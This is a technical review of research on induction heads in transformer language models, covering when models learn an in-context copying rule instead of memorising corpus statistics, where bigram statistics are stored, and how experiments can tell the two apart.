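In Song and colleagues' copying task, each sequence repeats a random segment. In one version, the researchers drew every repeated segment from a pool fixed before training. The model needed more training steps to learn the copying rule with 750 segments in the pool than with 1,000. With fewer than 740, it didn't learn the rule within 20,000 steps. Models trained on small pools could memorise the segments instead. These models made few errors on familiar sequences but didn't generalise to unfamiliar ones, and their attention patterns looked very different from those of models that copied.

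A model that has memorised a segment can complete it from the first few tokens without using the earlier copy. It should therefore also predict most of the first copy well, which the induction rule can't do.

The figure of 740 applies to one small model and a fixed amount of training. Learning slowed as the pool shrank, so a pool slightly below 740 might still have produced the rule in a longer run.

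The distance between repeats also has to vary, or the model may learn the positional shortcut described earlier. Kawata and colleagues proved how much variety a simplified one-layer model needs. Let q(ℓ) be the share of training sequences with a gap of ℓ filler tokens. The outcome depends on

R = (largest value of q(ℓ)/ℓ) / (sum of q(ℓ)/ℓ over all gaps)

Each gap length ℓ strengthens its own positional link, roughly in proportion to q(ℓ)/ℓ, where q(ℓ) is the share of training sequences with that gap. Matching the trigger token works at every gap, so all the gaps strengthen it together. R is the largest value of q(ℓ)/ℓ divided by the sum over all gaps. It is 1 if every sequence has the same gap, 0.27 for equally common gaps of 3 to 8 tokens, and 0.18 for equally common gaps of 30 to 35. If R is low enough, the model copies correctly at any combination of gaps; if R is too high, it fails on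 some of them. The threshold is roughly inversely proportional to the number of trigger tokens, because more triggers weaken the signal for matching.

### Four ways to predict a Markov chain

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* gives a much fuller account of how a model comes to use the rule or a table. In the Markov-chain task of Edelman and colleagues, every sequence had a new table of transition probabilities, so there was no fixed table to memorise. In this study, the researchers drew K tables once and generated every training sequence from one of them. Each table covered ten states, which serve as tokens. The model was a two-layer transformer with an MLP in each layer.

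Such a model can count transitions in the prompt, or it can work out which of the K chains produced the prompt and use what it has stored about that chain. The researchers compared its predictions with those of four ideal predictors, where G stands for generalising and M for memorising:

| Phase | What the model uses from the prompt | Where the prediction comes from |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | How often each state occurs | The prompt |
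| G2 | Which states followed the current one | The prompt |
| M1 | How often each state occurs | Stored tables of the chains that fit |
| M2 | Which pairs of states occur | Stored tables of the chains that fit |

G2 is the in-context counting that an induction head performs. M2 also adapts to the prompt, but by recognising a chain and looking up its transitions.

Suppose that in one training chain Y usually follows X and W usually follows Z. In another, Z usually follows X and X usually follows Z. If a prompt contains X Y many times, it probably comes from the first chain. When Z then appears for the first time, an M2 model predicts W, whereas an induction head has no earlier Z to match.

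On familiar chains, M2 therefore needs a shorter prompt than counting does. But if the prompt comes from a new chain in which Y usually follows both X and Z, M2 may still predict W, because the first training chain is the closest one it has stored. Its predictions depend on the prompt, so it appears to learn from context, but its transition probabilities all come from training. To distinguish M2 from the induction rule, researchers have to test the model on chains it didn't see in training.

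### How the model recognises a chain

The researchers traced the M2 circuit by replacing the signal along one connection at a time with its average and measuring how much the predictions changed. At each position, the first attention layer brings in the previous state, and the first MLP turns the pair into a vector, λ. The second attention layer averages these vectors over the prompt, and the second MLP combines the average with the current state:

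φ = average of λ(previous state, state) over the prompt

prediction = ψ(current state, φ)

The MLP is needed to compute λ. If λ were just one vector for the previous state plus another for the current state, the average would depend only on how often each state occurred and would contain no information about pairs.

The researchers call this circuit a task recognition head. Like the induction circuit, it begins by attending to the previous token, so finding a previous-token head doesn't show which of the two a model uses. The two circuits differ in the second layer, where an induction head attends to matches and the recognition circuit attends broadly.

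To test this account, the researchers took φ from a sequence generated by chain B and inserted it while the model processed a sequence from chain A. The model then predicted according to B's table. They also trained simple decoders on φ, and the results suggested that it encodes how likely each stored chain is rather than the transition frequencies in the prompt.

### Two thresholds

Nearly all the models began in G1. What they learned next depended on the number of chains:

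| Number of chains, K | Path during training |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | G1, then M1, then gradually M2 |
| About 94 to 7,000 | G1, then abruptly G2, and eventually M2 |
| Above about 7,000 | G1, then abruptly G2, which lasts |

The lower threshold depends on which circuit develops faster. G2 takes about the same time to learn whatever the number of chains, K, but memorising takes longer as K grows. The circuit that predicts better early on gets more weight in the output and therefore larger updates, which leaves smaller ones for the other. A small early lead can decide the outcome, even if the other circuit would eventually have predicted better. The researchers trained 64 models with K set to 94, each from a different random start. Some developed the induction head early, while others had not developed it after 50,000 steps.

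They then changed how fast the model learned each circuit. Slowing the learning of the induction circuit roughly doubled the threshold. Telling the model which chain each sequence came from, which made memorising faster, raised the threshold tenfold. A limit on what the model could store would not explain the doubling, because the model's architecture and capacity stayed the same.

The upper threshold seems to be a limit on storage, but the figure of 7,000 is an extrapolation. Between the two thresholds, models switched from G2 to M2 later as K grew, and a curve fitted to these delays becomes infinite at about 7,000 chains. Extrapolating the share of chains that models memorised gives about 5,000. A table for ten states has 90 free probabilities, so 7,000 tables contain 630,000 numbers. In a simplified model of the recognition circuit, the limit depended mainly on the size of φ and the depth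 of the second MLP. Removing one hidden layer from that MLP reduced the limit tenfold.

In the middle range, a model can have a working induction head at one point in training and rely on stored tables later. Evidence that a model follows the rule therefore applies only to the checkpoint that researchers tested.

The recognition circuit can also generalise. When K was large and φ had at least about 100 dimensions, one for each possible pair of states, the stripped-down model learned to read transition frequencies from φ. Without an induction head, it then predicted new chains almost as well as possible. Success on new chains therefore rules out a stored table but doesn't prove that an induction head made the prediction. It is less plausible that a language model counts token pairs this way, because covering every pair in GPT-2's vocabulary would take about 2.5 billion dimensions.

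The researchers also found what first moves a model from G1 towards the induction head. They reduced the attention layers to a few adjustable numbers and found that only two grew substantially: the first layer's attention to the previous state and the second layer's preference for matches. Weak regularities in the sequences start this growth. For example, averaged over all possible tables, the state just before the current one is slightly more likely than usual to come next, though no particular pair of states has to be common. When the researchers removed this regularity by resampling the second-to-last state, attention to the previous state grew more slowly, as their theory predicted.

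### Which repeats in a text produce induction heads

Ordinary text differs from both extremes of the Markov-chain task. Some pairs, such as "New York", are common throughout the corpus, while others, such as an invented character's name, recur only within one document. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, measured how much repetition within a text a model needs. They distinguished two quantities:

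- **Frequency** is the share of tokens at which some A appears again after an earlier A B.
- **Reliability** is the share of those cases in which B follows again.

They generated sequences from the bigram statistics of web text, set frequency and reliability to chosen values in the second half of each sequence, and trained 60 two-layer models. Reliability mattered more than frequency. With a frequency of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.1, 9% of tokens complete a repeated pair, the same as with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9. Induction heads did not form in the first case, where copying would be wrong nine times out of ten, but did form in the second.

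Aoyama and colleagues fitted a boundary between the settings that produced induction heads and those that did not:

reliability needed = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

Copying has to be right about 37% of the time if 10% of tokens offer a chance to copy, and about 89% of the time if only 1% do. These numbers come from small models reading 64 tokens at a time, so the general pattern is more informative than the exact values.

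The effect was similar in real English. Induction heads became stronger as the share of training passages with repeated pairs increased, and none formed when that share was only 30%. None formed when passages were 16 tokens or shorter either, probably because passages that short rarely repeat a pair.

The timing depended on how much text the model read at each training update. With B passages of C tokens per update, induction heads appeared after about

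updates = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

With 16 passages of 1,024 tokens per update, the formula gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. It fitted models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and adding model size to the formula didn't improve the prediction.

Aoyama and colleagues then replaced the web-text statistics with artificial ones. When each token was independent of the one before it, apart from the repeats they added, no head reached a high prefix-matching score even with frequency and reliability both at 0.9, though other measures showed partial copying. They conclude that some dependence between neighbouring tokens was necessary in this set-up. It can't be necessary in general, because Song and colleagues' model developed an induction head from independently drawn tokens. Their repeats were longer, which may have made the benefit of copying easier to learn.

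The distribution of token frequencies mattered only near the boundary. In one such case, an induction head formed only when a few tokens were very common, as in natural language, and the tokens also fell into categories whose members had similar successors.

### Tracing heads back to training examples

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* estimates how much each passage in a real corpus contributed to a model's induction heads. It uses influence functions, which approximate how a head would change if one training example had slightly more weight. The paper applies the method to Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters.

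The passages with the most influence were highly repetitive. They included XML files, LaTeX documents, program code, database rows and strings of gibberish such as "AczgAczgAczg". Such text contains many repeats that a copying rule predicts correctly.

The researchers then retrained the models on altered data. Removing the most influential passages, at most 10% of the total, delayed the induction heads, and duplicating them made the heads form sooner. Removing or duplicating random passages had little effect. The heads eventually reached similar scores either way, and the scores rose even when the researchers randomly excluded 95% of the training passages during the critical period. The most repetitive text therefore makes induction heads form sooner, but ordinary text also supports their formation.

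Another experiment gives more direct evidence that the content is unimportant. The researchers used a language model to describe the patterns in the influential passages and to write programs that generated new text with the same patterns. By the end of the period they studied, adding this artificial text had raised induction scores by about 10 to 16% across the four model sizes.

### Repeating whole documents

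Repetition has a different effect when the same documents appear many times during training. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained models on mostly new text, with a small portion repeated many times. The models performed worst with intermediate amounts of repetition. When 0.1% of the data appeared 100 times, making up 10% of the training text, a model with 800 million parameters performed about as well as one half its size.

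They explain this with a rough calculation. The larger model has a loss of about 2.0 per token on ordinary text, and the smaller one about 2.2. If the larger model memorises the repeated portion perfectly but becomes as poor as the smaller one on everything else, its average training loss is

0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98

This is slightly below 2.0, so training can favour memorising even though it makes the model worse on new text. The model can't memorise a large portion of the training data that appears only a few times, and memorising a tiny portion that appears thousands of times takes up little of its capacity.

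Repeated training text harmed copying more than general performance. Hernandez and colleagues tested copying with eleven copies of the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*. When repeats made up 3% of the training text, the worst-affected models copied only as well as models a third of their size, while their loss on ordinary text rose no more than it would from a 15% reduction in size. Their prefix-matching scores fell, on average, as much as they would from a 32% reduction in size.

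In one two-layer model, a skip-trigram head seemed to have replaced the induction head entirely, substituting a stored association for the copying rule. Hernandez and colleagues are more cautious about what caused the copying errors. They checked whether the induction head was less active or other heads were interfering with it, and found no clear evidence of either.

These findings can be reconciled with *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, where duplicating passages helped induction heads to form. Those passages contained repeated text, so each one gave the model many chances to copy. Hernandez and colleagues instead repeated ordinary documents, often enough for the model to memorise them. Once a model has memorised a document, it can predict the next token even where nothing in the context has repeated.

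### Removing the benefit of copying

If induction heads form because copying reduces the loss, removing that benefit should prevent them from forming. *In-Context Learning Without Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a training method called HAPAX. The model reads ordinary text, but a token doesn't count towards the loss if it has already appeared after the same preceding token in the passage. In a passage that repeats "public static void", the second "public" counts, but the second "static" and "void" do not. This rule excluded 31.7% of the tokens from the loss.

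The method makes copying harmful, because it removes the cases where copying an earlier pair would be right and keeps those where it would be wrong. In Aoyama and colleagues' terms, A B … A occurs as often as before, but its reliability is zero on the tokens that still count in training.

The researchers trained two models with a billion parameters each, one with HAPAX and one normally. An updated version of the work, *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Sahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2026), reports that the HAPAX model's accuracy on repeated random tokens was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 80% at some point in training, compared with one in the HAPAX model. Of the ten highest-scoring heads in the HAPAX model, six made the correct token less likely, so they attended to the right place without copying the token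 there.

Some prefix matching may persist because previous-token heads are useful for other purposes, such as joining the pieces of a word. The researchers took the output of a layer containing such a head from a partly trained model and inserted it into an untrained one. The highest prefix-matching score among the untrained heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. An untrained head can therefore have a slight bias towards prefix matching once it receives information about previous tokens.

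The HAPAX model kept much of its ability to learn from examples in the prompt when it could not copy the answer from them. For example, after "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a model should answer "Cairo". On 22 tasks of this kind, there was a statistically significant difference between the HAPAX model and the model it was compared with, and the HAPAX model did better on 13 of them. When the researchers made sure that none of the examples contained the right answer, it did better on 26 of 28.

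Results in the 2025 version vary widely by task. Accuracy at naming capitals rose from 29.6% to 42.3%, but accuracy at classifying sentiment fell from 64.1% to 15.8%. When a task has only a few possible labels, the right one often appears in the examples, so an ordinary model can gain from copying even when the task seems to require understanding.

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* found that promoting or delaying induction heads changed the models' in-context learning, measured by how much lower the loss was late in a passage than early on. On a similar measure, the HAPAX model got worse during training, although it could still learn tasks from examples. When Şahin and colleagues measured only tokens that copying couldn't predict, the HAPAX model scored slightly higher than the ordinary one. The loss measure therefore mostly reflects copying, so the evidence from tracing training examples shows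 much less about other kinds of in-context learning.

### Whether it matters which pairs recur

These experiments suggest that the rule forms when pairs recur often and reliably within a text but differ enough between texts that the model can't memorise them. If so, it shouldn't matter which pairs recur. The strongest evidence for this comes from Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), who replaced a model's vocabulary after its induction heads had formed, in *What Survives the Reset*.

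Researchers first trained 12-layer models on English, German, Turkish or artificial data. They then discarded the embeddings, output layer and tokenizer, and continued training on English with new random embeddings and a new tokenizer. This should have made any stored link between particular tokens useless. Even so, after 10 million words of the second stage, the best models that began with English had 45% lower perplexity, a measure of prediction error, than models that started from scratch. The best models that began with German had 35% lower perplexity, and those that began with Turkish had 37% lower.

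One group of models was trained in the first stage on only the part of speech of each word in an English text. These models also developed induction heads that they reused in the second stage, and their best perplexity was 20% lower. Models trained on sequences of 64 types of matching brackets developed no induction heads in the first stage, and their perplexity was only 11% lower. Bracket pairs recur often in such sequences, but one bracket predicts the next poorly, which fits the finding that reliability matters more than frequency.

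The researchers also moved parts of an English-trained model into a random one. The first layer, two previous-token heads and four induction heads provided 79% of the full model's advantage after 30 million words, while the first layer with six random heads provided 37%. When they instead randomised the first layer and induction circuit in the trained model and kept everything else, 6% of the advantage remained.

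Transplanted weights might still contain some information about English, so Fittschen and colleagues also built the circuit by hand. They measured a few properties of the trained circuit on random tokens and wrote entirely new weights with those properties. The model with the hand-built circuit reached a perplexity of 70.5, compared with 70.9 for the full English-trained model and 88.4 for a random start. The early advantage therefore did not require knowledge of which English words go together.

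The advantage was temporary, because models that started from scratch formed their own induction heads after about 15 to 30 million words. The experiment doesn't show that the heads remained free of corpus statistics, because later training on English could have changed their weights.

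## Where the rest of the model stores corpus statistics

Fittschen and colleagues built an induction circuit that contained no English word pairs, but a finished language model does store them. It can predict "York" after "New" in the first line of a text, before there is an earlier "New York" to copy. Researchers have found these statistics in several parts of the model, all of which add to the same logits as the induction heads. The prediction can therefore depend on corpus statistics even if the induction rule does not.

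### The direct path and single-token frequencies

The direct path amounts to the table W_U W_E, which has one score for every pair of current and next token. In a model with no layers, training would push each score towards the logarithm of that bigram's probability. In larger models, other parts also predict common pairs, and the direct path accounts for the bigram statistics they miss.

In some models, the direct path can't represent bigrams properly. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its embeddings and its output. If we ignore layer normalisation, the direct path's score for "Obama" after "Barack" is the dot product of the two embeddings, which is also its score for "Barack" after "Obama", so GPT-2 must store the order of each pair somewhere else. The direct path also tends to favour repeating the current token, because a vector usually has a larger dot product with itself than with other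 vectors.

Models also store how common each token is, regardless of what comes before it. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes two places where researchers have found this information. Bias terms at the output shift predictions towards common words, and "token frequency neurons" raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. A rare word therefore tends to start with a lower logit than a common one, so an induction head has to add more to make the rare word the top prediction.

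### Neurons that respond to particular tokens

Some of the missing pair statistics are in the MLPs. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) studies OPT, a family of models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters that Meta released in 2022. Each MLP neuron in these models is either off or adds its own fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation.

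Voita and colleagues recorded which tokens turned each neuron on, using more than 5 million tokens of text. They called a neuron a token detector if it met two conditions:

- It was on at least 95% of the time when one of its tokens appeared.
- Those tokens, at most five of them, accounted for at least 95% of its activations.

The largest model had 5,351 token detectors, most of which responded to variants of a single word. One responded to "weather" and "Weather" and raised the scores of "patterns" and "conditions". Another responded to "title" and raised the score of "holder". Each of these neurons works much like a row of a bigram table, since the current token selects the neuron and the neuron's vector raises the scores of likely next tokens. Together, the detectors covered more than 10,000 tokens, and each layer mostly covered tokens that earlier layers did not. Voita and colleagues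 also found neurons that respond to particular bigrams and trigrams, and larger models had more of them.

More than 80% of the token detectors also pushed the stream away from the token that triggered them. In a model with shared embedding and output matrices, this would help counter the direct path's tendency to repeat the current token.

A token detector responds to its token regardless of the earlier context. Even if a prompt has used "weather balloon" ten times, the "weather" neuron still promotes "patterns". The study shows that the weights contain lists of likely next tokens, but Voita and colleagues didn't remove the neurons, so it doesn't show how much the predictions depend on them.

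### A bigram model inside the language model

Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, looked for the smallest set of weights that could make bigram predictions without the rest of the model. They studied GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to about a billion parameters, released in 2019 and 2023. They kept the trained weights fixed and learned a mask, which assigns each weight a number between 0 and 1 and multiplies the weight by it. During this process, they gradually forced the numbers towards 0 or 1, so that in the end the mask either kept a weight or removed it. The mask minimised

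loss = cross-entropy(bigram prediction, masked model's prediction) + λ × (share of weights kept)

The first term rewards agreement with the corpus bigrams, and the second penalises keeping more weights than necessary. A larger λ gives a smaller subnetwork.

To measure the agreement, Chang and Bergen compared surprisals. A token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of its probability, so unlikely tokens have high surprisal. In every model, the best subnetwork's surprisals correlated above 0.95 with those of a real bigram model. For Pythia 1B the correlation was 0.987, compared with 0.632 for the full model, which also uses the earlier context. The correlation stopped improving once the subnetwork had roughly 10 million weights, whatever the size of the model. In Pythia 1B, 0.17% of the weights outside the embeddings were enough for a correlation of 0.959.

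The count of 10 million parameters understates how much of the model stores bigram statistics, because the mask left the embeddings and output matrix intact. Even with these included, the total is tiny compared with a full bigram table, so the statistics must be heavily compressed. The correlation probably reflects mostly common pairs, because Chang and Bergen measured it on ordinary web text.

The largest share of the subnetwork was in the first layer's MLP. By the end of Pythia 1B's training, 82.1% of the subnetwork's weights were in MLPs and 17.9% in attention heads. Most of the attention weights belonged to OV circuits, which makes sense because a bigram prediction doesn't require looking back at earlier tokens. But because the subnetwork includes some attention weights, this method doesn't cleanly separate stored statistics from the components that copy.

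Removing the subnetwork from the full model made its predictions drastically worse, and the model then generated text that repeated a single common token. Removing the same number of random weights, distributed across the model in the same way, had almost no effect. Showing that the trained model needs the subnetwork is stronger evidence than finding it, because masking can produce a partial bigram model even from an untrained network, especially one given trained embeddings, though with lower correlations.

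However, the damage doesn't show that every other component relies on bigram statistics, because the first MLP also prepares each token's representation for later layers. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, treat its output as GPT-2 small's "effective embedding", the version of the token that later heads read. Removing the subnetwork could distort that representation, and an induction head could then fail to match or copy tokens even if it doesn't use bigram statistics.

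### Corpus pairs first, copying later

Experiments by Bietti and colleagues show how one model can learn both kinds of pair. The successors of the trigger characters changed with each sequence, while the other characters in the 65-character vocabulary followed the bigram statistics of Shakespeare's text in every sequence. When the triggers were random, a two-layer transformer predicted their successors with 95% accuracy after the first appearance, compared with about 55% for a one-layer model.

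To see what each part had learned, Bietti and colleagues trained a simpler version with fixed random embeddings and a single matrix in place of the MLP. In the solution they worked out by hand, this matrix stores the corpus-wide pairs:

W_F = sum over all pairs (i, j) of log P(j after i) × u(j) e(i)ᵀ

Here e(i) is the embedding of character i and u(j) is the output vector of character j. When the current character is i, the matrix gives each possible successor j a logit of about log P(j after i). The two attention layers form the usual induction circuit and handle the pairs specific to each sequence.

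The trained model was close to this solution, with a clear but incomplete division between storing and copying. Early in training, predictions from W_F alone quickly approached the Shakespeare bigrams, while the induction head took longer to form. Later, W_F moved slightly away from the pure bigram table. Bietti and colleagues suggest this happened because W_F also received the induction head's output and could use it to improve the prediction.

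Full-sized models also learn corpus statistics early. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, compared 1,418 model checkpoints with n-gram counts from the training corpora. The models included transformers with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and smaller models of two other designs, Mamba and RWKV. In all of them, the predictions first resembled single-word frequencies, then bigram probabilities, and then the probabilities of longer sequences, up to five words. As agreement with longer n-grams increased, agreement with shorter ones fell, especially in the larger transformers.

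Michaelov and colleagues also tested how well a word's frequency, its five-word n-gram probability and its similarity in meaning to the context together explain the log-probability that models give it. At the single-word stage, these three measures explained 86 to 98% of the variation. Late in training, they still explained at least half, even in the largest models. Trained models still gave common words more probability than the five-word counts justified.

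Any model that predicts English well will often agree with n-gram counts, whatever mechanism it uses, so this result doesn't mean that half of a prediction comes from a stored table. The test also used words in single sentences, which rarely repeat a pair of words, so induction heads could contribute little.

Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, examined the weights themselves. They proved that early in training, the weights of an attention-only transformer stay close to formulas built from corpus statistics. The output matrix begins as a multiple of

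B(i, j) = P(i) × P(j after i) − P(i) / V

where V is the vocabulary size. This is how often the pair i j occurs, minus how often it would occur if every token were equally likely to follow i.

The attention weights also begin as corpus statistics. At this stage, a head favours earlier tokens that usually help predict what follows the current one. This preference resembles the plausibility term in an induction head's attention score. In Pythia-1.4B, the attention weights closely matched the theory early in training in every layer except the first, then gradually diverged from it.

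Induction heads in real models may therefore start out with some corpus statistics in their attention weights. Im and colleagues followed Pythia for only its first 512 training steps, so their results can't show how much of this information remains once the heads have learned to copy.

### How stored statistics and copying combine

The components' contributions add up in the logits, so the same boost from an induction head can have very different effects. Suppose the stored statistics give C a logit of 6 after A and give B a logit of 0, but B followed A earlier in the current prompt, so an induction head raises B's logit. The table shows the probability of B if B and C are the only candidates. In the last row, the corpus favours neither token, as with random tokens.

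| Stored logit of C | Stored logit of B | Induction head adds to B | B before copying | B after copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 4 | 0.2% | 12% |
| 6 | 0 | 8 | 0.2% | 88% |
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 50% | 98% |

The head follows the same rule in every row, adding 4 to B's logit and so multiplying the odds of B against C by e⁴, or about 55. This makes B almost certain when the corpus is neutral but leaves it unlikely when the corpus strongly favours C. In the second case, B overtakes C only if the head adds more than 6.

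A model can therefore fail to continue a pattern even when its induction head copies correctly. It can also give the right answer without much help from the head if the corpus already favours that answer. This could partly explain why the models that Song and colleagues tested still did well on ordinary prompts after losing many induction heads.

In the example, the head's boost doesn't depend on the stored statistics, but later layers can change how much the copied token affects the prediction. Bietti and colleagues saw signs of this when the triggers varied between sequences, which meant the model had to tell them apart from ordinary characters.

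Corpus statistics help distinguish trigger characters from ordinary ones. Suppose "z" followed "h" earlier in a sequence. That pair is rare in Shakespeare, so "h" is probably a trigger, and "z" will follow it again. If "e" followed "h" instead, "h" could easily be an ordinary character, and its next successor could be different. The trained model behaved roughly this way. Its induction head responded to all repeats, and the model usually followed it, but when the copied character was already one of the most likely successors in the corpus, the model tended to follow the corpus predictions.

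The choice of successors during training also affected copying. When Bietti and colleagues gave the triggers uniformly random successors, the model copied both random successors and those typical of Shakespeare well. When they trained it only on typical successors, it copied unusual ones less accurately. Ordinary text is probably closer to the second case, since most pairs that recur within a document are also plausible elsewhere. A language model might therefore copy plausible pairs more reliably than implausible ones, although the evidence comes from a small model with a vocabulary of 65 characters.

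### Heads that suppress copying

Some attention heads lower the logit of a token that the model would otherwise copy. McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression and studied it in head L10H7 of GPT-2 small. Their main example is the phrase "All's fair in love and". Earlier parts of the model promote "love", which is already in the prompt. L10H7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes the correct word, "war", more likely.

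The strict induction rule wouldn't predict "love" here, because "and" hasn't appeared before, so L10H7 also counters looser forms of copying. McDougall and colleagues use copy suppression to explain both the "anti-induction heads" that Olsson and colleagues reported earlier and the heads that lower the correct name's score in the task of identifying who receives an object.

An induction head searches for earlier copies of the current token, but L10H7 searches for the token the model is about to predict. McDougall and colleagues tested this by representing each prediction with the token's output vector and comparing that vector with every token's effective embedding. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, the strongest match was the token itself. GPT-2's shared embeddings could have produced such matches even if the head compared only current tokens, so the researchers repeated the test with the current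 token's effective embedding in place of the output vector. The matches were much weaker.

The head's output is similarly consistent. For 84.70% of tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to the token, that token is among the ten whose logits it lowers most. So the head applies nearly the same rule to most tokens, without needing a record of which token pairs are common. But the predictions it responds to can come from stored statistics as well as from copying.

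McDougall and colleagues then removed everything the head did except copy suppression. They kept its effect only for the attended tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and only where it lowered those tokens' own logits. This preserved 76.9% of the head's direct effect on predictions for ordinary web text, measured by KL divergence. They could not explain exactly when the head becomes active or how strongly it responds.

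Copy suppression makes it harder to measure an induction head's effect by removing the head. Suppose an induction head adds 8 to B's logit and a suppression head responds by subtracting 3, so B gains 5 overall. If we remove the induction head, the suppression head also stops subtracting 3, so B's logit falls by only 5, which understates the induction head's own contribution of 8.

McDougall and colleagues measured this kind of compensation in the task about names. They removed the three main heads that copy the correct name to the output and recorded how the later components changed. Two suppression heads accounted for 39% of the compensation. Other heads that had contributed little before also began to promote the correct name, which partly made up for the missing copying.

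## How to rule out that stored statistics explain the behaviour

Suppose B followed A earlier in a text, and a language model gives B a high probability when A comes up again. An induction head that follows the copying rule would explain this, but there are four rival explanations:

- **Frequencies in the head:** the head gives B extra attention or a larger boost because B often follows A in the corpus.
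- **Frequencies elsewhere:** the direct path or an MLP promotes B after A, and would do so even if the pair had not appeared in the prompt.
- **Both:** the head copies B from the prompt, and statistics stored in other components also raise B's logit.
- **Recognition:** the model identifies the source of the text and looks up what usually follows A there, as the memorising models did with their Markov chains.

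Researchers can test these explanations by changing the text, changing the model, or training a model that can't store pair frequencies at all.

### Pairs that the corpus doesn't contain

Researchers can start with pairs of tokens, A and B, that never occur together in that order in the training corpus. Finding them requires a model whose training corpus is public and searchable, such as Pythia. If no document has A directly before B, neither a table of raw counts nor a memorised source would predict B after A. A large rise in B's probability at the second A must then come from the prompt.

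A compressed table is harder to rule out because it can raise the probability of pairs that never occurred, such as the earlier "keep … in bay". Researchers therefore also need to measure B's probability at the first A. The direct path or an MLP would raise it at both As, while copying can raise it only at the second.

Unseen pairs can show that a head copies without help from pair frequencies, but not that it ignores those frequencies when they exist. A head that gives "York" extra attention after "New" might still copy an unseen pair such as "York seldom" well. Researchers have to compare unseen pairs with common ones to detect the extra attention. But common pairs tend to consist of common tokens, which models probably copy better whether or not the pair itself is common.

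Withholding pairs from training would solve this problem. Researchers could list 2,000 ordinary pairs, choose half at random, and delete every training passage that contains a chosen pair. They would also delete some passages that contain tokens from the other pairs, but not the pairs themselves, so that tokens in the two halves stayed about equally common. After training, any systematic difference in copying strength between the halves would be an effect of pair frequency. This effect could come from statistics stored anywhere in the model, so the experiment couldn't separate the head from other components.

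Testing a model on sources that were withheld entirely from training can rule out the possibility that it is recognising a source it has stored. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, the counting models predicted well on Markov chains that were absent from training, so they can't have been looking up a stored chain.

### Conflicts between the prompt and the corpus

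A prompt that contradicts a common pair can show how much the prompt and the corpus each contribute. Let A be "Barack", C be "Obama", and B be a token that follows "Barack" only in the prompt. Let D be B's logit minus C's logit at the final "Barack". If C has a stored advantage s, and copying adds h(B) or h(C) to the token it promotes, three prompts are enough to calculate all three quantities:

| Pair earlier in the prompt | Expected D | Example |
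|---|---|---|
| Neither | −s | −6 |
| A B | −s + h(B) | 2 |
| A C | −s − h(C) | −14 |

In the example, s is 6 and copying adds 8 to either token. If the last value were −17, copying would add 11 to "Obama", 3 more than to B. The extra 3 could come from pair frequencies in the head, from a later layer that strengthens expected copies, or from "Obama" being an easier token to copy.

If B overtakes C, the stored bigram can't be the only influence on the prediction. If B stays behind C, the head may still have copied correctly but added less than s.

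*Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024) studies how transformers learn both, and reports that truncating certain weights, particularly in the feed-forward layers (MLPs), can help a model reason from its prompt. This fits the idea that MLPs supply much of s and attention supplies h, but the theory behind the result covers only simple, controlled settings.

### Removing the head or the stored statistics

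Removing a component can show whether it produced an effect, which tests on text alone can't do. But removal also alters the residual stream that later heads read, so those heads may attend to different positions. To prevent this change in attention, researchers can record every attention pattern in a normal run, then remove the tested head's output in a second run while holding all the patterns fixed.

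If B's boost disappears in the second run, it depended on the head's output, so frequencies stored elsewhere in the model can't be the whole explanation. Frequencies stored in the head could still explain it, because the recorded attention pattern already includes any extra attention the head gave to a familiar pair, and removing the head's output removes both the copying and the stored preference.

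If the boost to token B remains after the head is removed, the head might still have been enough to produce it alone. Suppose B's logit must rise by more than 5 for B to become the top prediction, the head adds 8, and stored statistics add 7. Removing either one leaves B on top, so checking only the top prediction would suggest that neither matters. Measuring the change in B's logit shows both contributions, unless other components change their output in response to the removal, as the suppression heads in GPT-2 small do.

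Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, compare this kind of redundancy to a majority vote among identical voters. Any majority is enough to reproduce the result, so finding one doesn't identify every voter. Feucht and colleagues found similar redundancy in large models, where two sets of heads can each copy ordinary English words. *Some common confusion about induction heads* also reports heads in GPT-2 small that depend heavily on distant context but have low induction scores. Removing only the heads that pass the random-token test could miss these. A better experiment removes the induction heads alone, the stored statistics alone, and then both together.

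Removing the stored statistics is difficult. Researchers can subtract the direct path's contribution from the logits, but MLPs may store the same bigram statistics. The first MLP is the obvious layer to remove next, since it holds the largest share of the bigram subnetwork that Chang and Bergen found. But the induction head traced in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* received its queries, keys and values mainly through the first MLP, although the basic circuit doesn't need an MLP. Removing that layer could therefore stop a model from copying even if its copying didn't use bigram frequencies.

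Chang and Bergen also found that bigram information became less concentrated during training. In Pythia 1B, a subnetwork of about 500,000 weights could match bigram surprisals with a correlation of 0.949 at step 4,000, but only 0.919 at step 143,000. By then, the subnetwork had also spread across more layers and further into the attention heads. The stored statistics are therefore harder to remove from a fully trained model than from a partly trained one.

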